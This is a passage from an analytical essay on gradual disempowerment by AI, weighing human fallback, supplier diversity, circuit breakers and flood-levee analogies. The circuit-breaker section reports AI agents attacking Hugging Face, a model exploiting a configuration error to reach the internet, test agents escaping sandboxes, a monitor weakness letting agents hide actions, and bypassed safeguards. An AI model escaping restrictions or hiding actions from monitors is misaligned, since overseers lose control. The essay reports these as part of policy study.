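A human fallback protects H, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions' reliance on people depends mainly on Y − A. A state funded by taxes on AI profits loses little if its citizens stop working, however well they could manage on their own. Human fallback would therefore help most against the extreme outcome in which people can no longer feed or house themselves, and much less against the decline in their share of influence. This is an inference from a simple model with invented numbers, and it needs testing.

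### Testing the conclusion

The result might depend on the bargaining rule. An equal split of the surplus suits a dispute in which both sides live on what they can produce alone until they agree. If walking away is permanent, economists often use a different rule. The sides split the whole output equally unless one of them would do better by leaving, in which case that side gets just enough to stay. When output is 100, people with a fallback of 60 get 60, and people with a fallback of 20 get 50. When output is 1,000, the AI side could get 940 by leaving, so it gets 940 and people get 60 whether or not they have kept their skills. A fallback adds less to people's income under this rule, and their income in the larger economy still depends on how much the AI side needs them.

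The model may also overstate the value of a fallback, because it assumes the 60 is secure. People need land, energy and equipment to produce anything on their own. If the AI side outbid them for these, the 60 could fall to 10 even if people kept all their skills.

Politics challenges the conclusion more seriously, because people have votes as well as labour. If the benefits agency could run without AI, parliament could ban the AI system without leaving claimants unpaid. That independence from AI would support human influence even if the agency no longer needed caseworkers for its daily work.

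Suppose voters want a ban that would do the government 100 units of harm if the agency had no human fallback and 30 if it had one. Ignoring the voters would do it 50 units of harm through lost support. The government would then agree to the ban only if the agency had a fallback. If the government later came to depend so little on its citizens that losing their support did it only 10 units of harm, it would ignore them in both cases. Human fallback can therefore protect political influence while governments still have reason to listen to their citizens, but it doesn't create that reason.

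A human fallback could also make a small number of people indispensable. If the AI system is down for 1 per cent of the year and only caseworkers can replace it, the agency needs them for those 88 hours. They could refuse to work during an outage until the ministry dropped a cruel rule. A standby model that covered 99 per cent of the downtime would cut this to about 53 minutes a year. In this case, machine fallback would weaken human influence by removing one of the last occasions on which the agency needs people.

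Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems, for two reasons. Automating some tasks would cost more than it was worth, and the public would not accept dangerous systems without people in them. The first reason weakens as AI becomes cheaper and more capable. The second depends on consent, which people can withhold even if they have no special skill. If voters and courts accepted only benefit decisions made by people, the agency would have to employ caseworkers even if its AI system did everything better.

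## Provider diversity: less power for one supplier, no more for people

Buying AI from several suppliers protects a customer against the failure of any one of them, and may also protect it against a supplier's demands. This does not necessarily give caseworkers, claimants or voters more influence, and the usual downtime calculation does not measure whether it does.

### What extra suppliers do for downtime

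Suppose again that each supplier is down 1 per cent of the time. If three suppliers fail independently, all three are down together 0.0001 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a failed network, takes all three down at once 0.2 per cent of the time, and only their other failures are independent. They are then down together slightly more than 0.2 per cent of the time. Adding more suppliers with the same weakness can't reduce this below 0.2 per cent.

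| The agency's suppliers | Time without AI | Hours or seconds a year | Claims decided by caseworkers in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 88 hours | 5% |
| Three, fully independent | 0.0001% | 32 seconds | 5% |
| Three, with a shared cause | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 5% |

The last column never changes, because the benefits agency has delegated the same decisions in all three cases.

The 1 per cent figure may be too high. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks faults through users' reports, listed 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, lasting about 22.5 hours in total, or 0.26 per cent of the year. If Claude and Grok failed equally often, for about an hour at a time and independently of ChatGPT and each other, all three would be down together about once in 2,400 years. If every failure fell within the same 2,000 working hours each year, that would happen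 about once in 125 years.

The outage of 3 September casts doubt on the assumption that providers fail independently, although one event can't settle the matter. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the cause was coincidence or an unnoticed shared dependency. Diversity could still have helped that morning. Google's Gemini had more limited problems than the others, according to International Business Times Australia, and Anthropic reported errors in a specific set of Claude models. An agency with a backup contract for Gemini might have kept paying claims throughout.

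### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

If models from different companies judged cases differently, one could catch another's mistakes, and a claimant refused by one might get an independent judgment from another. Recent tests suggest that the models differ less than one would expect from the number of companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the paper looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time.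 On the other leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interviews. When the employers used a mixture of language models, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job. In a further simulation where each employer could hire only one person, similar rankings gave successful applicants a better choice of jobs. But an applicant whom one model ranks low can't count on another model ranking them higher.

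Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. These models come from the three companies whose chatbots failed together on 3 September. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pairs. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

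n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Here, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4.

This would affect an appeal at the benefits agency. Suppose two systems are each wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and the second hears appeals against the first. If their errors were independent, the second would repeat 8 per cent of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it would repeat 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60 per cent of them. The correlation comes from comparing chatbot answers, not benefit claims, and a real appeal may include new evidence, so the calculation shows only how large the effect could be.

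A serious objection is that models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, not because the models are alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned into slight disagreement. On the leaderboard with 349 models in the original study, some similarity remained, apparently among models from the same developer. On the other, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that their shared weaknesses made some questions look hard.

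Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the errors of five smaller models as a guide, and the correlation among the six advanced models they tested barely changed. This isn't conclusive, because advanced models may find different questions hard than smaller ones do. If the claimant's case is unusual and both systems get it wrong, she loses her appeal whether the systems share a flaw or the case is hard for any model. The explanation matters to the agency, though, because it needs to know whether a different model would do better.

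Buyers can look for models that differ in useful ways. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a method based on file compression to measure how differently 38 models generate text. The most different pairs shared about half as much excess failure as the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five smaller open-weight models to the six advanced ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

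### What a choice of suppliers is worth

Tieman and Markou argue that people should define diversity by what it is meant to protect. Having several suppliers clearly protects a customer's ability to leave one of them. EU law requires banks to have exit plans for the same purpose. If switching suppliers would cost the benefits agency 6 million, its current supplier could charge almost 6 million more than a rival before leaving became worthwhile. If the agency already used two models and could switch for half a million, the supplier could charge at most half a million more than a rival.

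A supplier can use its leverage for more than raising prices. It might refuse to let auditors test its model, or tell the minister that the model can't apply a new rule that parliament has passed. If the agency can switch to another supplier, the first one can't veto the rule. This protects voters' influence, provided that voters can influence parliament.

Using several models also gives people different answers to compare. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a minority of models gave the correct answer in about nine-tenths of the cases where the vote failed. A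 Colombian lawyer might have recognised that answer, but someone who knew no Colombian law would have had no good reason to overrule the majority. Comparison therefore helps most where people have kept the knowledge to judge the answers.

Competition between suppliers could raise people's income if the suppliers need them. The earlier bargaining example, in which people got 80 of the 100 that they and AI produced together, treated everyone who controls AI as one side. If two suppliers each offered to do the whole job, they would bid against each other, and people might keep nearly all of the 100. But in that example's larger economy, where AI hardly needs people, neither supplier gains anything by bidding for their cooperation, so people still get only the 60 they can produce alone.

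### Why switching may not help people

All the substitutes are AI, so, as with the bank's exit plan, it would be a mistake to assume that being able to change suppliers means being able to do without AI. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes a similar mistake in his own teaching. He thought that showing students several AI tools would stop them relying on one, but came to consider the connection "tenuous", because knowing about alternatives doesn't prevent attachment to a particular system. Even if the lesson worked, a student who split her homework among three chatbots might do no more of it herself.

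Easy switching between suppliers can also remove a reason to employ people. Suppose each hour without AI costs the agency 20,000, and a manual unit that costs 1 million a year can prevent 60 per cent of the damage. With one supplier and 88 hours of downtime a year, the unit prevents losses of about 1.05 million, slightly more than it costs. With three suppliers and 17.5 hours of downtime, it prevents losses of only about 210,000. A manager who values the unit only as insurance against outages, and ignores the caseworkers' other uses, will close it.

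Competition might also speed up delegation, because it gives suppliers reason to make their systems cheaper and automate more of the work. It also gives them reason to please users, who in the Claude study rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average. If users can change chatbots in a minute, a company that trains its chatbot to send people back to their own judgement may lose them to a more agreeable rival. This is an inference that the study didn't test. Competition can also slow delegation, since an agency that wants a system that refers difficult claims to caseworkers is more likely to find one if it can choose among several suppliers.

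### Power over people and power lost by everyone

Provider diversity mainly affects the risk that a few executives or officials use AI to control everyone else. It has less effect on the risk that competition and automated institutions leave everyone, even the executives, with little influence.

Suppose one company supplies the AI for 100 public agencies. An executive there who wanted to treat disability claims more harshly could do so at all 100 with a single update. If ten companies each supplied ten agencies, she could reach only ten, and would have to persuade nine rivals to make the same change at the other 90. A government that wanted to use the systems against its opponents would have to pressure ten companies instead of one. This is a substantial protection, although similar models might still treat some claimants badly at all 100 agencies without anyone planning it.

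Having ten companies to choose from may do nothing to prevent the second kind of loss. Suppose one offers a system that leaves a third of claims to caseworkers, while the other nine offer full automation for half the price. An agency with a tight budget will probably choose full automation, and the easier it is to switch, the sooner the one company will have to offer it too, even if its executives want to keep people involved. A monopolist could afford to keep them involved, though nothing would oblige it to. Reducing one company's power can thus intensify the competition that Kulveit and colleagues blame for gradual disempowerment. A law that required all ten to leave the same claims to caseworkers would ease that pressure without restoring a monopoly.

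### Institutions run by people

A mix of human-run and AI-run institutions would be a different kind of diversity. Tieman and Markou borrow the idea of response diversity from ecology, meaning that components that do the same job respond differently to a disturbance. Under the court ruling imagined earlier, three AI models would all have to stop deciding disability claims, but an office staffed by caseworkers could carry on.

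Suppose the benefits agency sends a random tenth of its claims to such an office. That is 80 cases a day, which would need 40 caseworkers making two decisions each. They would practise every day instead of one week a quarter, and could train others if the agency had to expand. The agency could also compare the office's results with the AI system's. If the AI system refused 25 per cent of claims and the office refused 18 per cent, differences between applicants would be very unlikely to explain the gap, because the agency assigned them at random. Claimants and journalists could then ask about the gap, though the comparison wouldn't show which decisions were right.

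Comparing AI systems with one another might be less revealing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the models' errors were so similar that the nine together provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Across three datasets, groups of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. The estimate for people may be too high, because it treats them as interchangeable and the correct answer was whatever most people had chosen. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better.

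If a human-run office employed 40 caseworkers at 50,000 a year each, it would spend 2 million on about 20,000 claims, or 100 per claim. The finance department could propose every year to close it, so the office would probably need protected funding. Caseworkers under pressure might also let an AI model draft their decisions, which would leave the office human-run in name only. Claimants with identical circumstances might get different results depending on where the agency sent them, and many people would consider that unfair. Human-run offices can also ignore the public, as many did before AI.

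Having people hear appeals would avoid some of these problems. If the agency refuses 200 claims a day and one in ten refused claimants appeals, ten caseworkers could decide all 20 appeals. They would see the mistakes that a second AI system might repeat. If the first system had to follow their rulings, those rulings could affect far more claims than the caseworkers decided. But they couldn't help refused claimants who never appealed, and they would still have to apply the minister's rules.

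## Circuit breakers: what they can stop and what restarts

A circuit breaker stops an AI service on purpose, while fallbacks and extra suppliers keep one running, so a circuit breaker looks more like human control than the other outage tools do. How much control it gives depends on what it measures, the threshold that triggers it, the action that follows, and the rule or person that decides when to restart.

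The software breaker described earlier restarts by itself once a trial request succeeds, but the benefits agency's freeze on automatic refusals lasts until a person has looked into what triggered it. This gives somebody a chance to demand a change before the refusals resume.

### How stock markets stop and restart

The best-known breakers halt trading on US stock markets. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987, and the financial industry adopted market-wide breakers the next year, according to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), a post by the American stock exchange IEX. A committee led by Nicholas Brady, later the US Treasury secretary, had recommended them to President Reagan. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* reports that the committee wanted a "time-out" in which traders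 could assess the situation and buyers could come forward.

Today's breakers trip when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day (MarketBeat, 2020). IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide for financial lawyers, explains that the pause is automatic and covers all shares and options. After a 15-minute halt, trading resumes without anyone's approval.

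These breakers tripped once before 2020, in October 1997, and then four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. After each halt, trading resumed under the same rules, open to the same investors and trading software. The designers intended this, because they wanted only to give people time to think before trading resumed. Like the benefits agency's three-month alarm, the breakers miss slow falls, because each day's close becomes the new baseline.

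Economists have long debated whether breakers make panics worse. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before trading stops, which pushes prices towards the threshold (the "magnet effect"). The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy also describes the opposite possibility, that traders hold back orders that might trigger a halt. China introduced breakers in 2016 and suspended them after four days because critics blamed them for worsening panic selling.

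Research on March 2020 is more favourable. WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that returns stabilised afterwards, though its members have an interest in defending their rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices swung more and trading became more expensive immediately after markets reopened, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. Four halts in one crisis are a small sample, and earlier studies, mostly of limits on single shares, disagree about the magnet effect.

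A rule that limits delegation to AI could cause a similar rush. Suppose parliament announced that in six months it would freeze the share of each agency's decisions made by AI at whatever level it had reached by then. An agency that had planned to go from 30 to 50 per cent over three years would have a reason to get there before the deadline. A fixed ceiling of 40 per cent would remove that reason, but managers might evade the ceiling by having caseworkers sign decisions that the AI system had already made.

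### Designing a breaker for disempowerment

Choosing what a breaker for gradual disempowerment should measure is hard. The AI system's share of decisions is easy to count, but a rising share doesn't necessarily mean that claimants are losing influence. The agency could instead count how often claimants' objections change a rule. This measures their influence more directly, but the numbers would be small. If objections change an average of four rules a year, independently of one another, about one year in eleven will have one change or none by chance. A breaker that tripped after one such year would produce false alarms, and one that waited for three in a row might trip too late.

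Somebody also needs the authority to trip the breaker. The agency's managers have a reason not to, because they rely on the savings from AI to balance their budget. A court can act only if someone brings a case. Claimants have the most reason to stop the system but can't trip the breaker themselves. They would have to persuade the minister, and might fail if they had already lost most of their influence. Parliament would therefore have to give claimants or an independent body the right to trip the breaker while it still had reason to listen to claimants.

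The restart is the most difficult part. Suppose the breaker trips when the AI system decides 55 per cent of the agency's 800 daily claims. An engineer can pause the system with a command, but if the agency switches it back on a week later, it will decide 55 per cent again. Freezing the share at that level would cost the agency only the savings it had hoped to make from further automation. Returning the share to 10 per cent would require staff to decide 720 claims a day instead of 360. If each caseworker decides two claims a day, the agency would have to recruit, train and pay 180 more.

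### What it costs to stop

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an off switch works only if people recognise the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt those parts without creating a greater hazard. An organisation might have the legal right to stop a system and physical access to its machines, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper's test is therefore "whether delegation remains reversible in practice". It lists six things that affect people's capacity to intervene: whether they can locate the process, observe it, act with authority and isolate the relevant parts, how much depends on the system, and whether an independent fallback exists. The analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure these factors or specify how they combine.

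According to the same analysis, redundancy can preserve essential services during a deliberate shutdown, but extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to interrupt. If the minister switched off the benefits agency's main model because it was applying a cruel rule, the standby model might take over within seconds and apply the same rule, so the circuit breaker would have to stop both.

A simple calculation shows how dependence on an AI system makes stopping it more disruptive. Assume the system wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the claims it decides, and each claimant affected waits five working days for a successful appeal. If the minister stops the system for a day, caseworkers raise their output by half through overtime, and the remaining claims wait until the system returns the next day.

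| AI system's share of decisions | Wrongful refusals a day | Total days of waiting caused by one day's mistakes | Total days of waiting caused by a one-day stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 40% | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| 55% | 22 | 110 | 260 |
| 95% | 38 | 190 | 740 |

As the agency delegates more, the harm from stopping the system grows faster than the harm from its mistakes. Once the delegated share passes 40 per cent, a one-day stop makes claimants wait longer than the mistakes do. The minister's legal powers and the switch are the same in every row. Keeping more practised caseworkers would lower the figures in the last column.

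A stop can still be worthwhile at a highly automated agency if it leads to a repair. With a 95 per cent automated share, a five-day stop to correct the fault would add 740 undecided claims a day and cause 11,100 days of waiting in total. Leaving the fault in place for a year of 250 working days would cause 47,500 days of waiting. But if claimants objected to having a machine decide their claims at all, a repair would not satisfy them, and switching the system off for good would require the 370 extra caseworkers mentioned earlier. Dependence on the system therefore weakens people's power to end its use much more than their power to interrupt it.

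### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government stopped a widely available AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, while its other models kept running.

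The decision followed private warnings. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing sources, that Amazon called officials the night before to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

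This circuit breaker had a powerful action but no published threshold. It also raises the question of whose influence a breaker protects. Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*, citing the broadcaster TV 2 Denmark, reports that European companies and public authorities had already used the models. American voters could at least hold their government to account for the order, but people in Denmark could not, even though it affected their public services.

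The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and customers regained access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as earlier access for government testers, faster warnings about ways around the safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of them built on existing cooperation. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

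The government's control over the restart may have given it more influence than the stop did. A stock exchange reopens after 15 minutes without anyone having to promise anything, but Anthropic needed official permission. The government could insist on commitments because Anthropic had a product it couldn't sell, while officials could wait. In the benefits agency's fifth year, these positions would be reversed, because a supplier could go without one customer's fees for a month more easily than the minister could leave thousands of people without housing support.

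Most customers could wait too. They could go back to the models they had used a few days earlier or switch to another company's. Andreas Prins of SUSE, which sells open-source software, said in Xataka's *Andreas Prins, experto en soberanía digital* that the suspension did little damage in Europe because firms had not had time to build the models into critical processes. He thought the same order three to five months later would have done far more damage. Prins has a commercial interest in selling alternatives to American suppliers, and his forecast is untested, but the reasoning is sound. Dagens reports that Denmark's government expects AI to free at least 50 million hours of public-sector work by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. If the state no longer employed people to do that work, a similar order in 2035 would be much harder to bear.

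Much of the advice after the suspension concerned access to AI. *Total Recall*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, recommends tested fallback models and software that can redirect work to another provider. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some researchers call for European models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute prefers to secure access to American ones through contracts and trade policy. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes many firms as unwilling to give up the performance and scale of American suppliers. Like any wider choice of suppliers, these responses could make a foreign government's order less damaging and still not help an office work without AI.

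### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has a rule that works more like an ordinary circuit breaker. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it expanded the software that monitors its models when they use tools, such as programs that run code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated investigators examine suspicious activity and that OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

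The rule makes a pause the default when people are unsure, which helps because they often won't understand an incident within half an hour. It also costs money. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored activity needs. In August, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, and it acknowledged that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays.

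OpenAI stopped more activities in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal work in which those models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The pause therefore probably disrupted OpenAI's researchers more than its customers.

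OpenAI decided when to stop, what had to change and when the changes were sufficient. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The models therefore resumed under tighter restrictions, which is better than a pause that changes nothing.

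Outsiders had less opportunity to judge the restart. The Straits Times dates OpenAI's statement about it to 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. A circuit breaker that relies on those monitors would not have tripped on the hidden actions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

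Using AI agents to test the defences was sensible, since they found flaws that people had missed. But OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Staff could then still have the authority to pause a system but rely on AI advice about whether to pause it and when it was safe to restart. If they stopped all their AI systems at once, they would also be switching off the ones that protect the others.

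### Easy stops and hard ones

The June and September stops are good evidence that people can halt advanced AI. A government cut off access to a commercial model within hours, and a company paused work on its most valuable systems for 11 days. In both cases, the people in charge then allowed the same kinds of use to resume, with stronger safeguards against hacking. Neither stop concerned human influence or required anyone to take back work that AI had been doing for years.

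A harder test would be to switch off every AI model for a month at an office that had relied on them for a decade. Managers could agree to this more easily if they had kept enough staff to cope, so testing only volunteers would make stopping look easier than it is. An unplanned stop at an office without those staff would be more informative, but it would harm the people waiting for the office's decisions.

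The power to interrupt an AI system still gives people real influence, because it can prevent immediate harm and whoever controls the restart can demand changes. If the system decides 20 per cent of the agency's claims, the minister can switch it off until the supplier accepts human appeals, and caseworkers will decide every claim in the meantime. If it decides 95 per cent, she can make the same demand, but the supplier knows that 740 more claims will go undecided every day until she gives in.

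## The levee effect: how protection increases exposure

The worry that safer AI encourages dependence has a parallel in flood control. Researchers have studied for decades whether protecting people from a river leads more of them to settle beside it. They have mainly studied levees, the banks and walls that keep rivers off the surrounding land. The levee effect is the growth of settlement behind flood defences, which raises the damage when the defences fail.

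### Gilbert White's argument

In the early 1940s, according to the National Academies, engineered structures such as dams and levees seemed enough to keep flood damage in the United States low. The geographer Gilbert White disagreed in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), calling floods "acts of God" but writing that "flood losses are largely acts of man". Outside a few river basins, the danger from the water had changed little, but people had moved into its path. He estimated the resulting property losses at more than $75 million a year, and probably more than $95 million.

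White thought that public policy contributed to this. The federal government paid at least half the cost of protective works. These works made life safer for people already on a floodplain and encouraged others to join them. Flood forecasts and disaster relief had a similar effect by reducing the losses newcomers could expect to bear. Congress did not require limits on new building in return for protection. As a result, individuals and local governments depended more and more on federal leadership and money.

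He listed eight ways to adjust to floods, from insurance to raising the land, and considered protective works such as levees the most reliable. He also counted new building on protected land as a benefit. One of his examples of wise adjustment was New Orleans, where people carried on their business while a levee held back a river crest high above the streets. *Sociohydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Sivapalan and colleagues, 2019), a review of how people and water systems affect each other, uses the same city as an example of the levee effect. New Orleans raised its levees for decades as it grew, and the flood of 2005 was catastrophic.

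The levee effect is a cycle. A levee stops the small floods that used to come every few years, so people forget the flooding and land near the river looks safe to build on. Eventually a flood comes over the levee and hits more houses than it would have before. The town builds a higher levee, and people start building near the river again.

Suppose a town has 1,000 houses. A small flood comes once every ten years on average and does 5,000 of damage to each house, while a large flood comes once a century and does 100,000. The average annual loss is 1.5 million, with 0.5 million from small floods and 1 million from large ones. A levee that stops only the small floods cuts this to 1 million. If the town then grows to 1,500 houses, the loss returns to 1.5 million, and at 2,000 houses it reaches 2 million. Forgetting can also bring the loss back to 1.5 million, even if the town doesn't grow. This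 happens if residents who have never seen a flood leave their belongings on the ground floor, raising the damage from a large flood to 150,000 per house.

The levee can leave residents better off even though the town's flood losses have risen. At 2,000 houses, each household expects to lose 1,000 a year, compared with 1,500 before the levee. If living by the river is worth 2,000 a year to each new household, the newcomers gain 1,000 a year on average and the original residents save 500, not counting the cost of the levee. This holds only if residents understand the risk and pay for the damage themselves.

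### A model of the loop

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, turned the loop into equations for an invented town called WetTown. The model has five main variables:

| Variable | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| F | Share of the town that a flood destroys, from 0 to 1 | Higher water and a shorter distance to the river increase it |
| G | Size and wealth of the town | It grows faster near the river and shrinks after floods and spending on levees |
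| D | Distance from the river to the centre of the town | It rises while people remember floods and falls as they forget |
| H | Height of the levee | People raise it after a flood if this is worthwhile and affordable, and it decays in between |
| M | Awareness of flood risk | It jumps after a flood, then fades by about 5 per cent a year |

When the river rises W metres above its banks, the damage is

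F = 1 − exp[−(W + ξH) ÷ (αD)] if W + ξH is greater than H, and zero otherwise.

The term ξH is the extra height that levees add to high water by stopping the river from spreading out. In the simulations ξ is 0.5, so a 10-metre levee adds 5 metres. The constant α, which is 0.01, reflects the terrain.

With these values, a town without a levee, 2,000 metres from the river, loses 18 per cent of its wealth when the water rises 4 metres and 26 per cent when it rises 6. Suppose it builds a 10-metre levee and moves to within 1,000 metres. The 4-metre rise now reaches 9 metres at the levee, and the town stays dry. The 6-metre rise reaches 11 metres, goes over the top and destroys 67 per cent of the town. If the town had built the levee but stayed where it was, the same flood would have destroyed 42 per cent. Moving closer also raises the town's growth rate between floods from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent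 a year.

In the model, the town retreats from the river as long as its memory of floods, M, is greater than D ÷ 12,000, where D is its distance from the river in metres. At 2,000 metres, that threshold is about 0.17. A flood that destroys 40 per cent of the town raises M by 0.4, but only by 0.2 if people respond by raising the levee, because the work makes them feel safer. If M starts at zero and the town stays at 2,000 metres, M remains above the threshold for more than 17 years if people don't raise the levee, but for less than four if they do.

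The model assumes that people become aware of the risk only through floods. Di Baldassarre and colleagues base this partly on interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90 per cent of whom named previous floods as the main source of their awareness. Only 5 per cent mentioned official information.

The researchers ran the model for 2,000 years with cheap, moderately priced and expensive levees. When levees are expensive, WetTown never builds any. Every high water floods the town, but the damage is moderate, and after about 1,000 years it settles at a stable distance from the river. Cheap levees prevent many small floods but expose the town to rare disasters. Their effect on growth depends on how well they last. If they lose about half their height in 200 years, the town with cheap levees grows least. If they lose only about 5 per cent, it grows most, even though its few floods are more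 severe. The model therefore does not imply that a town would be better off without levees.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues call their model an educated hypothesis, not a way to predict what will happen in a particular place. It treats the town as one unit, although some residents can't afford to move and others have more to gain by staying. Their real-world example is Occhiobello, on the Po in Italy, where the levees and the population grew together until a levee failed in 1951. The population fell sharply, people built higher levees, and growth resumed. This history illustrates the loop, but one town isn't enough to show how common it is.

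### Do more people build behind levees?

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, looked for the effect across the contiguous United States. They used about 70 years of annual land-cover maps to compare urban growth before and after the construction of thousands of levees from a national database. After construction, the annual rate of urban expansion rose by 62 per cent in the floodplains behind the levees, compared with 29 per cent in the surrounding counties.

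The county figure shows that growth was speeding up more widely, so the levees can't explain the whole 62 per cent. Ding and colleagues interpret the difference as a clear change in how people perceived the risk, but land-cover maps don't record what people believed. A developer who correctly understood that a levee had made floods less frequent would also have had a reason to build. Their paper, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, acknowledges that urban growth is not the same as flood risk. It also shows that growth slowed in some counties after the levee was built.

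*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compares housing construction in areas with and without new levees. It uses difference-in-differences, like the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, and finds that new levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent. The effect lasted for decades but shrank over time.

Building 50 per cent faster increases the total number of houses by much less than 50 per cent. If the town in the earlier example adds 15 houses a year with a levee instead of 10 without one, it has 1,300 houses after 20 years instead of 1,200. Average flood losses are then 1.3 million a year, compared with 1.8 million without the levee. The extra building cancels a sixth of the levee's saving, which fits Georgic and Klaiber's conclusion that development may partially offset the reduction in risk. However, a great flood would now cost 130 million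 instead of 120 million.

Settlement may also lead to levees. In the WetTown model, flood damage grows with the town's area, but the cost of a levee grows only with the length of the town's edge. A town with four times the area has four times as much to lose, but its levee costs only twice as much, so a large town can justify a levee that a small one can't. Real towns might also build levees because they are growing or expect to grow. Difference-in-differences accounts for this only if the protected and unprotected areas would have followed similar trends without the levees.

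### Two banks of the Jamuna

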